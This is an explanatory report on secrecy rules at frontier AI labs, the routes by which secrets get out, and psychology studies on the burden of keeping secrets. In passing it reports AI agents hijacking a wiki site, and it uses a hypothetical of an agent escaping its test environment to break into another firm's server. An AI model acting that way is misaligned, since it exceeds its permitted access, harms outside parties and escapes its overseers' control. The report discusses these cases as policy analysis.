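# Secrecy at frontier AI labs: its burden on staff and its effect on leaks and whistleblowing

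## What AI labs keep secret and how secrecy might cause disclosure

Frontier AI labs are the companies that build the most capable AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Like most technology companies, they require staff to keep much of what they learn at work secret. They enforce this by limiting who can open which files, using non-disclosure agreements (NDAs, contracts that forbid revealing stated information), monitoring computers and messages, and disciplining anyone who breaks the rules. This report calls all of these measures "secrecy rules".

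The rules protect valuable secrets, but they also burden staff. An engineer who can't tell a spouse what went wrong at work, or ask a friend on another team whether a worry is reasonable, carries a secrecy burden, meaning the stress, isolation and preoccupation that come from having to keep a secret. That burden may affect only staff well-being. But if it also makes people more likely to talk, a stricter rule could cause more disclosure than it prevents, so anyone who writes such rules needs to know whether it does.

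AI labs used to publish far more of their research. In 2017 Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in an open paper, and researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train a model on people's judgments of its behaviour. By the early 2020s the labs were holding results back. In *How useful is the information you get*, an essay for the AI-safety organisation Redwood Research, Buck recalls that OpenAI finished the main training of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it and kept its reasoning model o1 secret for ten months. VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* quotes an October 2023 statement in which OpenAI said it shared the weights of its proprietary models only with its partner Microsoft and was investing in safeguards against insiders. Competition has since shortened the delays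 before release, and California now requires labs to report to a state office every three months on the risks of models they use internally. Buck still expects more secrecy if one lab pulls well ahead of the others.

### What labs keep secret, and from whom

Labs guard a model's weights most closely, to keep them from rivals, criminals and foreign states. Weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model. A 2024 report on protecting weights by RAND, a research organisation, called them the "crown jewels" of an AI organisation because they are the product of its spending on data, algorithms and computing power, and because a thief could abuse them almost without restraint.

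Training methods can be worth even more than model weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND report (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), points out that stolen weights let a thief use one model, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief builds afterwards, provided the thief has the computers and engineers to apply it. From 2012 to 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months. Methods are also much harder to secure than weights, which can stay on a server. A method may fit into a few sentences, and it sits in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' heads.

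It is unclear how much an outsider would gain from learning these secrets. Buck guesses that for a well-connected safety researcher, a job inside a lab is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, and notes that models with freely downloadable weights are not far behind closed ones. This is one person's estimate of how useful the information is for safety work, and a competitor would value it differently. Still, it suggests that many lab secrets go out of date quickly.

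Labs keep product plans secret mainly from rivals and the press, because a competitor that learns of a product early can copy it or time its own launch against it. They keep security details from attackers, and therefore from most of their own staff, because a description of the defences helps attackers get past them.

Labs also keep secret some safety findings and incidents, such as a test in which a model showed a dangerous ability, or an AI agent that broke into somebody's computer. The motives for secrecy are more mixed here. Details of a flaw can help people exploit it, and a full account may reveal how the lab trains its models. A lab may also want to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits and regulators. *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. OpenAI reportedly knew for months, and the public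 learned of it from independent researchers. The people at risk from such an incident are often outside the lab, so the public has a stronger claim to this information than to a launch date.

Labs also keep many of these secrets from some of their own staff by restricting each piece of information to a particular group, called a compartment. These restrictions are fairly loose at present. Buck estimates that a technical employee's knowledge is still closer to the chief executive's than to a well-informed outsider's.

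Written rules cover only some of what people at work keep quiet about. In *Secrecy at Work*, a book on how secrecy shapes organisations, Costas and Grey distinguish formal secrecy, which rests on official rules or laws, from informal secrecy, which rests on social norms. Their examples are Google's search algorithm for formal secrecy and the gossip about Steve Jobs's illness before Apple announced it for informal secrecy. They also describe a variant of informal secrecy, open or "public" secrecy, in which everyone involved knows something and nobody speaks of it openly. At a lab, the access list for the model weights would be formal secrecy, and a quiet word between friends about a failed training run would be informal. If a whole team knew that a safety test was rushed and nobody raised it in a meeting, that would be an open secret.

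The distinction matters to anyone writing rules because NDAs and access lists cover only formal secrecy. A lab could rewrite all its contracts without making staff any freer to mention the rushed test. Costas and Grey also argue that information can gain value because people keep it secret, so organisations with a strong habit of secrecy hide more than they need to. This adds to the burden on staff.

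### Four ways a secret gets out

Disclosure means any release of secret information to someone not cleared to have it, whatever the motive. Security professionals treat it as part of insider risk, the chance that someone with authorised access causes harm. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026) quotes the official US definition, which covers harm done "wittingly or unwittingly". That definition is too coarse for designing rules because it groups careless employees with spies.

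Ines, a hypothetical researcher, tests models at a lab. She learns that an AI agent escaped its test environment and got into another company's server, and that her lab has told neither the company nor any regulator. The lab forbids staff from discussing incidents outside the response team.

Ines might let the secret out by accident, by leaving the incident log open on a train or answering a stranger's friendly question too fully at a conference. The rule reduces this risk by limiting how many people have the log, although a sweeping rule gives staff little guidance on which details matter. Some accidents involve no talk. *Closing the AI Security Gap* reports that in March 2026, a misconfigured publishing system at Anthropic revealed information about Mythos Preview, a model the company had not yet announced. Later that month, Anthropic accidentally exposed the source code of its programming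 tool Claude Code.

Or she tells a journalist, because she is angry or sick of holding it in. This is a leak, meaning a deliberate, unauthorised disclosure to the press, the public or another outsider that is not made for money or for a rival. (US officials use the word more narrowly, for giving classified information to the media.) The rule makes her leak a sacking offence. It also stops her from talking the matter over with a trusted colleague first, which might have been enough.

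If Ines copied the log and took it to a competitor for a better job, that would be theft, meaning taking secret information for personal gain or to benefit a competitor or foreign state. Access limits and download records are the main defenses against this, and how lonely the rule makes her feel probably matters much less. Real cases are often hard to classify from outside. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Claims Ex-Employee Sent 100+ Secret Device Files to Personal Accounts* (2026), OpenAI alleges that a former employee took files about an unreleased device before returning to Apple. Apple denies this and says its own review found no supporting evidence.

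Finally, Ines might report the incident to the lab's board or to a state regulator because she thinks people are in danger. This is whistleblowing, which means reporting suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who may be able to act on it, inside or outside the organisation. If she goes to a manager who already has clearance, the secret stays among people cleared to know it. But the lab's rule, read literally, forbids her to approach the board or the regulator, and she may stay silent for fear of punishment even where the law protects her, which lawyers call a chilling effect.

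An employee's legal protection depends heavily on whom she tells. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI, whom Nolan quotes, says California law protects whistleblowers from dismissal when they go to the government, law enforcement or someone inside their company, but not when they go to the press or a private third party. A report with that kind of protection is called a protected disclosure. An employee who takes a safety worry to a private research group could therefore be a whistleblower in the ordinary sense of the word but a leaker in her employer's eyes, with no legal protection. A recipient of this kind was at issue in OpenAI's dismissal of three researchers in October 2026.

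### How a rule might lead to a disclosure

Secrecy rules may cause some of the disclosures they are meant to prevent, because keeping secrets can burden staff. Suppose a lab forbids an employee, Ines, to discuss an incident at work. She thinks about it at home, dodges questions over dinner and drifts away from friends she can no longer be open with. This burden may lead her to resent the lab, or simply to need to talk to somebody, and she then tells someone who has no clearance.

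There are decent reasons to expect a secrecy rule to burden employees. *Secrets at work* (Slepian, Anicich and Halevy, 2024) argues that talking about oneself and one's work is one of the main ways people become close, so a rule against discussing work should leave employees more isolated, which is stressful. The employer also imposes the secret, and people tend to resist limits they did not choose. Employees can feel this burden outside conversations too. *The Costs of the Secrets We Keep*, from the Association for Psychological Science, explains that Slepian's research on personal secrets treats secrecy as the intention to withhold something and concealment as the act of holding it back while talking to someone. By that definition, employees are keeping a secret even when they are not talking to anyone.

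The later steps are more speculative. Costas and Grey describe the temptation to reveal a secret, or to hint at having one, to unburden oneself or show one's importance. If Ines needed to talk, she would probably confide in a partner or an old friend, and the lab might never find out. She would be more likely to go to a journalist if she had a grievance.

Secrecy can also fail to cause disclosure, or make it less likely. Slepian and colleagues found that keeping an employer's secrets brings a feeling of status along with the isolation, and that the status makes work more meaningful. Someone who feels trusted may become more loyal, though a few will be tempted to show off. Penalties also discourage disclosure, since giving away an employer's secret can get someone fired or prosecuted, whereas confiding a personal one often brings sympathy. An employee who badly needs to talk may instead confide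 in a cleared colleague, if the compartment is big enough to include one she trusts.

Bletchley Park, the British codebreaking centre of the Second World War, does not fit the theory well. Its staff grew from about 200 to almost 10,000, all under orders to say nothing of their work to spouses, friends or even colleagues in other sections. Costas and Grey record a series of minor breaches during the war, but the central secret did not come out until 1974. So a very burdensome secrecy rule can coexist with very little leaking. But the staff were helping to win a war, and most of them did not know what they were really working on, so they had little to disclose. Ines, by contrast, knows exactly what her secret is and may doubt that keeping it benefits anyone but the lab.

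### Other explanations for disclosure

Disclosure has several possible explanations besides the burden of secrecy, and the simplest is wide access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues argue that the more people work with a method, the higher the risk that it gets out. Contractors add to the number of people with access. According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an unauthorised group reportedly reached Mythos Preview in April 2026 through access that Anthropic had given to a contractor.

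Some of the best-known betrayals were for money, including that of Robert Hanssen, an FBI official who passed secrets to a foreign power. Others come from divided loyalty to a cause, a country or a next employer. Ana Montes, an analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied out of political conviction. But it is easy to assume a motive too early. *FBI arrests OpenAI employee accused of placing recording device* (Tucker, 2026) reported that prosecutors had charged an OpenAI engineer over an audio recorder hidden in an executive conference room. They did not explain in the complaint what the engineer wanted with the recordings. Prosecutors later cited the engineer's "ties to Saudi Arabia" in arguing for detention (Law360, *Ex-OpenAI Engineer Must Stay In Custody In Recording Case*), but no motive has been established in the case.

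An employee who believes that strangers are in danger may speak up out of conscience, even if the secrecy rules are light and morale is good. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues include whistleblower reporting and protection among the basic security measures a lab should have. They put these at the second of their five levels, well below fences and on-site living quarters.

Much disclosure is probably just carelessness. The 20 specialists whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted put human sources at the top of their list of threats, including employees who give things away in casual conversation or conference talks. Their ranking is based on judgment rather than a count of incidents. Buck mentions that researchers at AI companies occasionally volunteer what sound like important proprietary secrets. Outsiders can't tell whether these researchers are careless, showing off or relieved to be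 talking at last.

Which of these explanations is correct affects what a lab should do, especially in the case of access and burden. A lab should reduce the number of people who know each secret if wide access is the main problem, but doing so could backfire if the main problem is burden, because those who still know the secret would have fewer colleagues to confide in. The two explanations are also hard to tell apart in data. People who know the most secrets bear the greatest burden and also have the most to disclose, so they might account for more leaks even if the burden had no effect.

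Researchers have tested parts of this chain but not the whole. The step from rule to burden has the best support. Slepian and colleagues studied 12,211 participants through surveys and experiments, but the final outcome in their model is job satisfaction, not disclosure. Records of past insider cases offer evidence on the step from grievance to disclosure, but a grievance can come from a missed promotion as easily as from a secrecy rule. The step in between, from the burden of an employer's secret to a grievance or an urge to tell, has the least evidence. A good test of the whole chain would measure the burden before any disclosure and compare employees with similar access. That will be hard to do at a lab because serious leaks are rare and undetected leakers would be counted as people who kept the secret.

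## Experiments on what keeping a personal secret does to people

Most research on the burden of secrecy concerns personal secrets, such as an affair, a debt or an illness. These differ from an incident log at an AI lab, but psychologists have studied them for much longer than they have studied employers' secrets. Some of the claimed harms have held up much better than others. In the 1990s researchers looked for the source of the burden in conversations where a person has to hide the secret, while most recent work looks at how often the secret comes to mind at other times.

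### Hiding a secret in conversation

In 1995 the psychologists Julie Lane and Daniel Wegner proposed the preoccupation model of secrecy. In this model, a person tries not to think about a secret so as not to blurt it out. On Wegner's theory, one mental process pushes the thought away while another keeps checking whether it has come back. The checking keeps the thought easy to recall, so it returns, especially when the person is busy with something else. The person then tries harder to suppress it, and the cycle can end in preoccupation.

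Lane and Wegner gave people trivial secrets to keep, such as the word "mountain". According to Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky (2019), people tended to fail to suppress thoughts of the secret when a second task also took up their attention. Smart and Wegner later studied a real secret. They had women with eating disorders talk to a stranger and asked some to hide the disorder. The women who hid it had more unwanted thoughts about it.

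People may be better at suppressing their own secrets than the model implies, because they get a lot of practice. In one experiment by Slepian and colleagues, people tried harder to push away thoughts of a secret than thoughts of other private information, but did not find the secret any more distracting.

In 2014, Clayton Critcher and Melissa Ferguson tested which part of hiding something is tiring. In a mock interview, they forbade some volunteers to use very common words, such as "don't", and others to use a word that is easy to avoid, such as "breakfast". The volunteers then took a Stroop test, naming the ink colour of a word while ignoring its meaning. Those who had avoided the common words did worse. In a related experiment, heterosexual volunteers had to answer questions about their ideal dating partner without revealing their sexual orientation, which meant watching for every "he"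 and "she". The tiring part seems to be constantly monitoring what one says. If so, a lab employee should find it easier to avoid one codename than to avoid saying anything about what she does all day.

It is less clear that the effort of keeping a secret impairs performance on later tasks. Critcher and Ferguson gave the Stroop test after the interview, when the volunteers no longer had anything to hide. A drop in performance at that point fits the theory of ego depletion, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. Large replications have found little support for this theory. In 2016, 23 laboratories tested it on more than 2,000 people and found an effect close to zero. A 2021 project with 36 laboratories and more than 3,500 people found an effect only slightly larger.

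Neither project repeated the interview experiments, so the Stroop result may still be right. But it relies on the same two-task design and would need a large replication before anyone could tell a lab that guarded conversations make its engineers worse at their work. The simpler claim that guarding one's words is hard during a conversation does not depend on ego depletion.

### The steep-hill studies

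Michael Slepian of Columbia Business School has led much of the later research. In *The physical burdens of secrecy* (2012), Slepian and three colleagues asked some people to recall a big secret and others a small one, then had them judge the slope of a hill in a picture. People who recalled a big secret judged the hill steeper, as if they were carrying a load. A 2014 follow-up by the same group reported that revealing a secret also affects such judgments.

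Other psychologists could not reproduce the original result. Etienne LeBel and Christopher Wilbur repeated the hill experiment twice, with much larger samples, and found no effect. Diane Pecher and colleagues could not reproduce it in two more experiments, and they found no effect when they pooled eight sets of data.

Slepian and his co-authors replied with four new studies. They accepted that the size of a secret does not reliably change how steep a hill looks, but argued that preoccupation matters instead. People who had a secret on their minds a lot judged the hill steeper, whether the researchers measured the preoccupation or prompted it. This is a reasonable idea, but the original group proposed it after its first hypothesis had failed, and judgments of hills are too weak a basis for secrecy rules. The idea did lead towards the more useful question of how often people think about their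 secrets.

### Thinking about a secret when alone

Lane and Wegner remarked that "secrecy is something one can do alone in a room", but treated this as a marginal case. Slepian, Chun and Mason, in *The Experience of Secrecy* (2017), treated it as the normal one. They define secrecy as an intention, and give the example of a job candidate who has no other interviews lined up and prepares an answer to hide this in case she is asked. By their definition, she has a secret even if nobody asks.

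Slepian (2022) later developed this into a model in which intending to keep a secret makes a person more alert to reminders of it. If a reminder comes up in conversation with someone she is keeping it from, she has to hide the secret; otherwise, her mind may wander to it.

To measure both, the 2017 team collected secrets from 2,000 people and sorted them into 38 common types, then asked new participants which types they had. For each secret, participants reported how often in the past 30 days they had thought about it while away from the person they were keeping it from, and how often they had needed to hide it from that person. The average participant had 13 of the 38 types and had told nobody about five of them.

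The first group of participants, 192 people with 2,636 secrets, thought about a given secret roughly 4.2 times a month and hid it 1.8 times. When the researchers asked about one significant secret kept from a romantic partner, the figures rose to 13 and 7. Tourists and picnickers in New York's Central Park also thought about their secrets more often than they hid them. The researchers found the same pattern when they collected daily reports for five days instead of asking people to recall a whole month.

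Part of this gap arises because people spend more of the day away from any given person than talking to them. In a further study of 600 people, Slepian and colleagues also counted thoughts that occurred while participants were with the other person. When they were together, participants thought about a secret 2.2 times a month and hid it almost as often, 2.0 times.

Participants rated how each secret affected their lives, from −6 (much worse) to +6 (much better). The finding on well-being that gets more attention is that they gave lower ratings to secrets they thought about more often. How often they had to hide a secret made no detectable difference once the researchers had allowed for how often they thought about it. But the link with thinking is weak, since ten extra thoughts a month went with a rating only 0.2 to 0.3 points lower on this 13-point scale. In the three largest studies the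 average rating was close to zero, so people apparently felt that a typical secret did them little harm or good.

These are also correlations, and the causation could run either way, since a secret that is ruining someone's life will come to mind often. The 2017 team came closest to a causal test in an experiment with 200 people in relationships. They randomly assigned half to recall a significant secret they were keeping from their partner, and half to recall something significant and unpleasant about themselves that their partner already knew. The secret group had thought about their secret an average of 9.1 times in the past month, and the other group had thought about what they recalled 9.4 times. The two groups were also equally satisfied with their lives.

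This result casts some doubt on the theory. If an unpleasant fact comes to mind just as often when people don't need to hide it, they may be preoccupied with the fact and not with the secrecy. But the secrets were milder than the known facts, so an equally unpleasant secret might have come to mind more often.

The one difference between the groups was that people in the secret group felt less authentic with their partner the more often they thought about the secret, whereas thinking about a fact the partner already knew had no link with authenticity. In the secret group, people who felt less authentic were also less satisfied with life. Bedrov and Gable (2023), in *How Much Is It Weighing on You?*, developed an 18-item questionnaire on secrecy burden. According to the Association for Psychological Science, they also found that people who ruminated more on a secret felt less authentic and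 less able to cope with it. But the link between thinking about a secret and dissatisfaction is fragile, because when the 2017 team held authenticity, negativity and some personality differences constant, people who thought about their secret more were slightly more satisfied with life.

Researchers have also studied what makes a secret come to mind. Slepian, Kirby and Kalokerinos (2020) found, in four studies of 1,000 people, that people think more often about secrets they feel ashamed of and less often about those they feel guilty about. Davis and Brazeau followed 143 people who were keeping a secret from their partner for six weeks. Participants who feared discovery more, or who expected worse consequences from revealing the secret, were more preoccupied with it, up to two weeks later. Harsher penalties might therefore make a lab's staff more preoccupied with its secrets, although nobody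 has tested this and being dismissed is quite different from angering a partner.

Surveys that find more distress among people with many secrets may partly reflect personality. Blomqvist, Csizmazia and Van der Hallen (2025), in *Self-concealment predicts use of secrecy and attitude toward secrecy*, surveyed 220 people, mostly young adults. Those who habitually hide things about themselves kept more secrets and viewed secrecy more favorably, but did not rate themselves as better at it.

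### Diaries and phone surveys

Asking people to remember a month of passing thoughts is a poor way to count them, so Bianchi, Greenaway and colleagues (2024) asked at least once a day. In their first study, 174 people reported every evening for a week on their most important secret. They reported thinking about it two or three times a day and hiding it about once a day. In the second study, 133 people answered short surveys on their phones six times a day. They reported thinking about their secret 31 times a week and hiding it 17 times. Before the week began, the same people had estimated that they thought about it 11 times a week and hid it 3 times.

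It is unclear which figures are more accurate, because people may forget most of the moments when a secret crosses their mind, or frequent surveys may remind them of it. If the surveys were prompting the thoughts, the counts might have risen during the week, but Bianchi and colleagues found that the counts fell. They accept, though, that joining a study about secrets could have raised the counts from the start.

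In the phone surveys, negative feelings about the secret averaged only 22 on a scale of 0 to 100, and participants' sense of control over it averaged 71. So a secret can come to mind several times a day without causing much distress. But participants varied greatly in how often they thought about their secrets, and a lab that looked only at the average could miss a few people who think about theirs almost constantly.

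Mood predicted these thoughts better than personality did. When people felt worse than usual about their secret, they were more likely to be thinking about it roughly two hours later, even after the researchers controlled for how much they were already thinking about it. Most personality traits made no consistent difference, and neither did loneliness. Spending more time than usual with the person they were keeping the secret from made people more likely to have to hide it, but no more likely to think about it.

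The effect may also run the other way, from thoughts to mood. *The Nature and Consequences of Mind-Wandering to Secrets*, a preprint, describes a 14-day diary study of 240 people and a week of phone surveys with 207. People felt worse when a secret came to mind spontaneously, and still felt worse about two hours later, but not when they thought about it on purpose. Perhaps deliberate thought is more like working on a problem, such as deciding whom to tell. Together, the two sets of phone surveys suggest a loop in which feeling bad brings the secret to mind and thinking of the secret makes people feel bad. Neither is an experiment, so a third factor, such as a quarrel with the person concerned, could be causing both the thoughts and the bad mood.

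### Loneliness and fatigue

Slepian, Halevy and Galinsky looked for a burden that people feel whenever they think about a secret, even with nobody to hide it from. They suspected that it comes from a conflict between wanting to avoid the trouble that would follow if the secret came out and wanting the closeness that comes from talking openly. They expected reminders of this conflict to make people feel alone and, as a result, tired. By tired they meant the weariness of sitting through a dull talk one can't leave, not a drained supply of energy, so this idea does not depend on ego depletion.

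In seven experiments, online participants were asked to recall important personal information. Some were randomly assigned to recall information they were deliberately keeping secret, and the rest to recall information that nobody else happened to know but that they would discuss if it came up. This is a clever comparison because both groups recall something other people don't know, but only the first group intends to keep it from them.

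In the first experiment, with 169 people in the final sample, those who recalled a secret scored 4.5 out of 7 on feeling alone with the information, against 3.2 for the others. Slepian and colleagues found a similar gap in all five other experiments in which they asked the same questions. In the seventh experiment they asked about the conflict directly, and people with secrets were more likely to say that the information got in the way of being close to others.

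The effect on fatigue was less consistent. People who recalled a secret reported feeling more tired in five of the six experiments that measured it. In the exception, everyone recalled an ambition, such as a hoped-for career, and those whose ambition was secret felt more alone with it but no more tired. In nearly all the other experiments, the secrets were more unpleasant than what the comparison group recalled. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but the ambition result suggests that some of the fatigue comes from thinking about something unpleasant. If so, staff who are hiding an exciting product might feel cut off from their friends but not tired, while staff who are hiding a safety failure might feel both.

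The remaining experiment measured behaviour. After recalling their secret or their undisclosed information, 175 people worked on 50 anagrams for as long as they liked, with no reward for solving them. Those who recalled a secret worked for 7.8 minutes and solved 21.6 anagrams on average, and the others worked for 6.9 minutes and solved 23.1. Both differences are small enough to be due to chance.

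The researchers nevertheless report an indirect harm, because people who felt more alone did give up sooner. But among people who felt equally alone, those with a secret worked about two minutes longer, so there was no overall effect. All of these experiments are also limited in what they can establish, because the researchers randomly assigned only which piece of information each person recalled, and nobody in the study acquired a secret or got rid of one.

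### Secrets confided by a friend

People choose to keep most of the secrets described so far, but an employee has to keep her employer's. The closest equivalent in private life is a secret that a friend confides. Slepian, Chun and Mason left confided secrets out of their list of 38 types because they thought other people's secrets might work very differently. They suggested that keeping a friend's secret could do some good by creating intimacy.

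Slepian and Katharine Greenaway found in 2018 that people felt closer to a friend who had confided in them, but felt burdened when the friend's secret was often on their minds or when they had to hide it on the friend's behalf. The Association for Psychological Science also notes that confiding can create a bond on both sides. So people can find a secret burdensome even if it isn't about them and they didn't choose to know it. This evidence is mostly correlational, however, and a person may think more about a friend's secret because it is upsetting.

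A friend's secret may be less of a burden than one's own. Suppose a man learns that his friend is about to leave her husband. He may have to dodge questions at dinner, but he has done nothing to be ashamed of, and he can talk about it with the friend. If he disapproves, or is also close to the husband, he may find the secret harder to keep than one of his own, because revealing it isn't his decision.

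Lane and Wegner's volunteers in the 1990s kept a secret because someone in charge had told them to, which makes their situation closer to keeping an employer's secret than the situations in newer studies. The experiments were still artificial, since nobody cares about the word "mountain", and Slepian (2024) criticises the early research for treating secrecy as if it were the same thing as hiding something in conversation.

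### Which costs are well supported

Almost all of this evidence is self-reported. That is unavoidable for loneliness, which is a feeling, but it is a bigger problem for claims about performance, where the few objective measures show little effect. None of these harms is, by itself, evidence that a person burdened by a secret will reveal it.

| Claimed cost | Support | Type of evidence |
|---|---|---|
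| The secret often comes to mind outside conversation | Good, though the counts vary widely with the method | Self-report, in surveys by Slepian and colleagues (2017) and diaries by Bianchi and colleagues |
| Feeling alone with the secret | Good | Self-report, in randomised recall experiments by Slepian and colleagues (2019) |
| Feeling tired when thinking about the secret | Fair, but absent for secret ambitions | Self-report, in the same recall experiments |
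| Mental effort while hiding the secret | Fair | Laboratory tasks, mostly with trivial or assigned secrets |
| Low mood after the secret comes to mind uninvited | Fair, but cause and effect are unclear | Self-report, in diaries and phone surveys |
| Burden from a friend's secret | Limited, and offset by greater closeness | Mostly self-report |
| Lower overall well-being | Weak: a small correlation, and no difference in the randomised comparison | Self-report |
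| Worse performance on later tasks | Weak: the Stroop result needs replication, and the anagram experiment found no overall effect | Measured performance |
| Coming to mind more often than other unpleasant facts | None in the one direct comparison | Self-report |
| Hills looking steeper after recalling a big secret | Failed to replicate | Judgments of a picture |

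## What changes when the secret belongs to an employer

In *Secrets at work*, Slepian and colleagues made the first large-scale attempt to measure how keeping an employer's secrets affects people, using five main studies and two supplementary ones. They define an organisational secret as information about a workplace practice or activity that an employee has to keep from outsiders, colleagues or both.

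Columbia Business School reports that 93% of the workers surveyed had kept a significant secret for an organisation at some point. These secrets commonly concern clients, finances, products, future plans, and hiring and layoffs.

### Isolation and status

In a pilot study, people who kept highly confidential secrets for their employers often spoke of feeling isolated, but they also spoke of a sense of status. Slepian and colleagues built a model with two paths to explain this. On the first path, employees who can't talk freely about their work feel isolated, which is stressful. On the second, employees take access to a secret as a sign that people above them trust and value them, which gives them a sense of status and makes their work seem more meaningful.

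Stress then lowers job satisfaction, while meaning raises it. The paper compares this to having children, which can make life both more stressful and more meaningful. Status here means feeling that others respect you, which is different from having power. In *Office Confidential* (Harrison, 2024), Nir Halevy, one of the paper's three authors, explains that people with access to a secret feel valued but can do little with what they know.

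The model predicts that people who keep secrets for an employer are more stressed overall. It also predicts that they feel more isolated, and that people who feel more isolated are more stressed. Statisticians call this second pattern an indirect effect. It can show up in the data even when there is no detectable difference in overall stress, as happened in the first two studies.

### Current and former secrets

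For Study 1, the researchers recruited 592 full-time employees in the US and UK through an online research platform. Participants marked which of nine categories of work secret they had to keep now or had once had to keep. They reported 3,046 secrets, 2,483 of them current. Former secrets are a sensible comparison because an employer once had a reason to hide them too.

Participants rated how isolated each secret made them feel and how exclusive it was, on scales from 1 to 7. A week later, 496 of them rated how stressful and how meaningful it was to keep each one. The ratings were fairly low, averaging 2.5 for isolation and 3.0 for stress.

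Current secrets scored 0.14 points higher than former ones for isolation and 0.19 points higher for status. The researchers had also predicted that current secrets would be more stressful and more meaningful, but neither prediction was confirmed. The difference in stress was 0.06 points, which could easily be chance. The difference in meaning was 0.07 points and was statistically significant only in some versions of the analysis.

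Slepian and colleagues suggest that former secrets can remain stressful, for instance when sensitive information becomes public. Another possible explanation is that the effect on stress is real but too small for a study of this size to detect. Each extra point of isolation was associated with 0.31 points more stress, so an extra 0.14 points of isolation should add only about 0.04 points of stress. Status was also weakly linked to stress, which would add another 0.01 or 0.02. The total roughly matches the 0.06 points the researchers observed.

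The researchers did find indirect effects of secrecy on stress through isolation and on meaning through status, though the effect on stress was only just significant (p = .046). Columbia Business School's summary of the research says that Study 1 showed higher stress, without mentioning that the direct comparison did not show this.

The result for status is also weaker than it looks, because the two questions behind it measure how exclusive the secret is at least as much as how important it makes people feel. One asked whether "only a special set of people" knew the secret, and the other asked whether only higher-ups did. People will say yes more often about something that is still secret.

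### Job adverts that mention secrecy

Study 2 was a true experiment using a hypothetical job. The researchers showed 771 employees an advert for one of four roles, including a software engineer, at a salary of $85,416. Half the adverts also said that the job involved highly confidential information, that the law required staff to keep it secret, and that they would have to sign NDAs.

People who read the version with secrecy expected to feel more isolated (by 0.36 points out of 7) and higher in status (by 0.38), and to have more meaningful work (by 0.25). They did not expect more stress (a difference of −0.02), so the stress prediction failed for a second time.

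The indirect effect appeared again, because people who expected more isolation also expected more stress. But total expected stress did not rise, so something else about the secretive job must have made it sound less stressful. Slepian and colleagues think participants may have relied on stereotypes about such jobs. Perhaps they pictured a stable government post. The experiment measures what people expect before they start a job, and those expectations may be wrong. An applicant to an AI lab might foresee the loneliness of a secretive job without foreseeing the stress.

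### Secrets kept from colleagues

In Study 3, the researchers randomly assigned 600 employees to recall one of three kinds of real secret: an employer's secret that they kept only from outsiders, an employer's secret that they also kept from some colleagues, or a secret that a coworker had confided in them. After exclusions, mostly of people who couldn't think of a suitable secret, 460 remained.

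| Average rating, from 1 to 7 | Employer's secret, kept from outsiders and some colleagues | Employer's secret, kept from outsiders only | Coworker's secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isolation | 2.78 | 2.34 | 1.96 |
| Status | 2.79 | 2.69 | 2.23 |
| Meaning | 2.96 | 3.15 | 2.30 |

Employers' secrets scored higher than coworkers' secrets on all three ratings, and on stress as well. The researchers had predicted the differences in status and meaning. They had not expected one in isolation or stress, because earlier experiments had shown that personal secrets are isolating too. So this study produced better evidence of stress than they were looking for. (The paper gives the same average stress, 2.82, for both groups with an employer's secret. This is probably a misprint, since its own statistical tests imply a figure of about 3 for the group that also kept the secret from colleagues.)

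The most interesting comparison for a lab is between people who kept an employer's secret only from outsiders and people who also had to keep it from some of their colleagues. The second group felt more isolated by 0.44 points (p = .02), a modest gap of about a quarter of a standard deviation. The groups did not differ detectably in status, meaning or stress.

The comparison was exploratory: Slepian and colleagues planned it but did not predict the result, and they ran it on four outcomes. If there were no real differences, at least one of four independent tests would still reach p = .02 about one time in thirteen. The secrets may also have differed in content. A secret that staff keep from one another is more likely to be about layoffs or misconduct, whereas a secret kept only from outsiders is more likely to be about a product. If so, the content of the secrets explains some of the extra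 isolation.

Still, the result is plausible. The researchers attribute it to people losing a chance to bond with colleagues when they can't share information with them. Hiding something from colleagues may also take more work, because one sees them every day. *The benefits and burdens of keeping others' secrets* (Slepian and Greenaway, 2018), which studied secrets that friends confide, found that the more a secret overlapped with people's own social network, the more often they had to hide it and the more burdened they felt. An AI researcher whose friends and partner all work in the same field would have this problem at home as well.

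A lab that divides its staff into compartments creates this kind of secret. Ines, the hypothetical researcher who knows that an AI agent escaped its test environment, has to hide this from colleagues at the next desk. Study 3 gives some reason to think that hiding it from them is lonelier than hiding it from the outside world. But the evidence is a single exploratory comparison, which can't show how much lonelier it is or whether the loneliness would make her more likely to tell someone.

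### Whether any confided secret brings status

Study 4 tested whether status comes from employers' secrets in particular or from being trusted with any secret. The researchers randomly assigned people to recall an employer's secret, a coworker's, a friend's or their family's, and 607 remained after exclusions. Employers' secrets brought the most status and meaning, exceeding family secrets by 1.18 points for status and 0.59 points for meaning.

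Slepian and colleagues conclude that people get status from a secret when they keep it on behalf of a group at work. A coworker's secret brought no more status or meaning than a friend's, and it isn't enough for a whole group to share the secret, as a family does. This status is the clearest difference between an employer's secret and the personal secrets that psychologists usually study.

As in the recall experiments on personal secrets, the researchers randomised only which secret people thought about. Study 3 also leaves the order of events unclear, because its data also fitted a reversed model in which stress led to isolation, rather than isolation leading to stress. The reversed model did not fit consistently in the other studies that measured all four feelings.

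### What 8,419 federal employees reported

The largest study used a general survey of working life in the US federal civil service. The Merit Systems Protection Board, which monitors employment practices there, ran the survey in 2016 across 24 agencies. Employees answered questions on stress, meaning and overall job satisfaction, all scored from 1 to 5. They also reported whether their job involved information that had to stay secret by law or executive order for national defence or foreign affairs, and whether their agency had asked them to sign an NDA in the past two years. Slepian and colleagues classed a job as requiring secrecy if the employee answered yes to either question, as about 35% of their sample did.

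Employees in jobs that required secrecy scored 0.057 points higher on stress and 0.128 points higher on meaning than colleagues in the same agency whose jobs did not. Both differences were statistically significant, so the predicted link between secrecy and stress finally appeared in real jobs.

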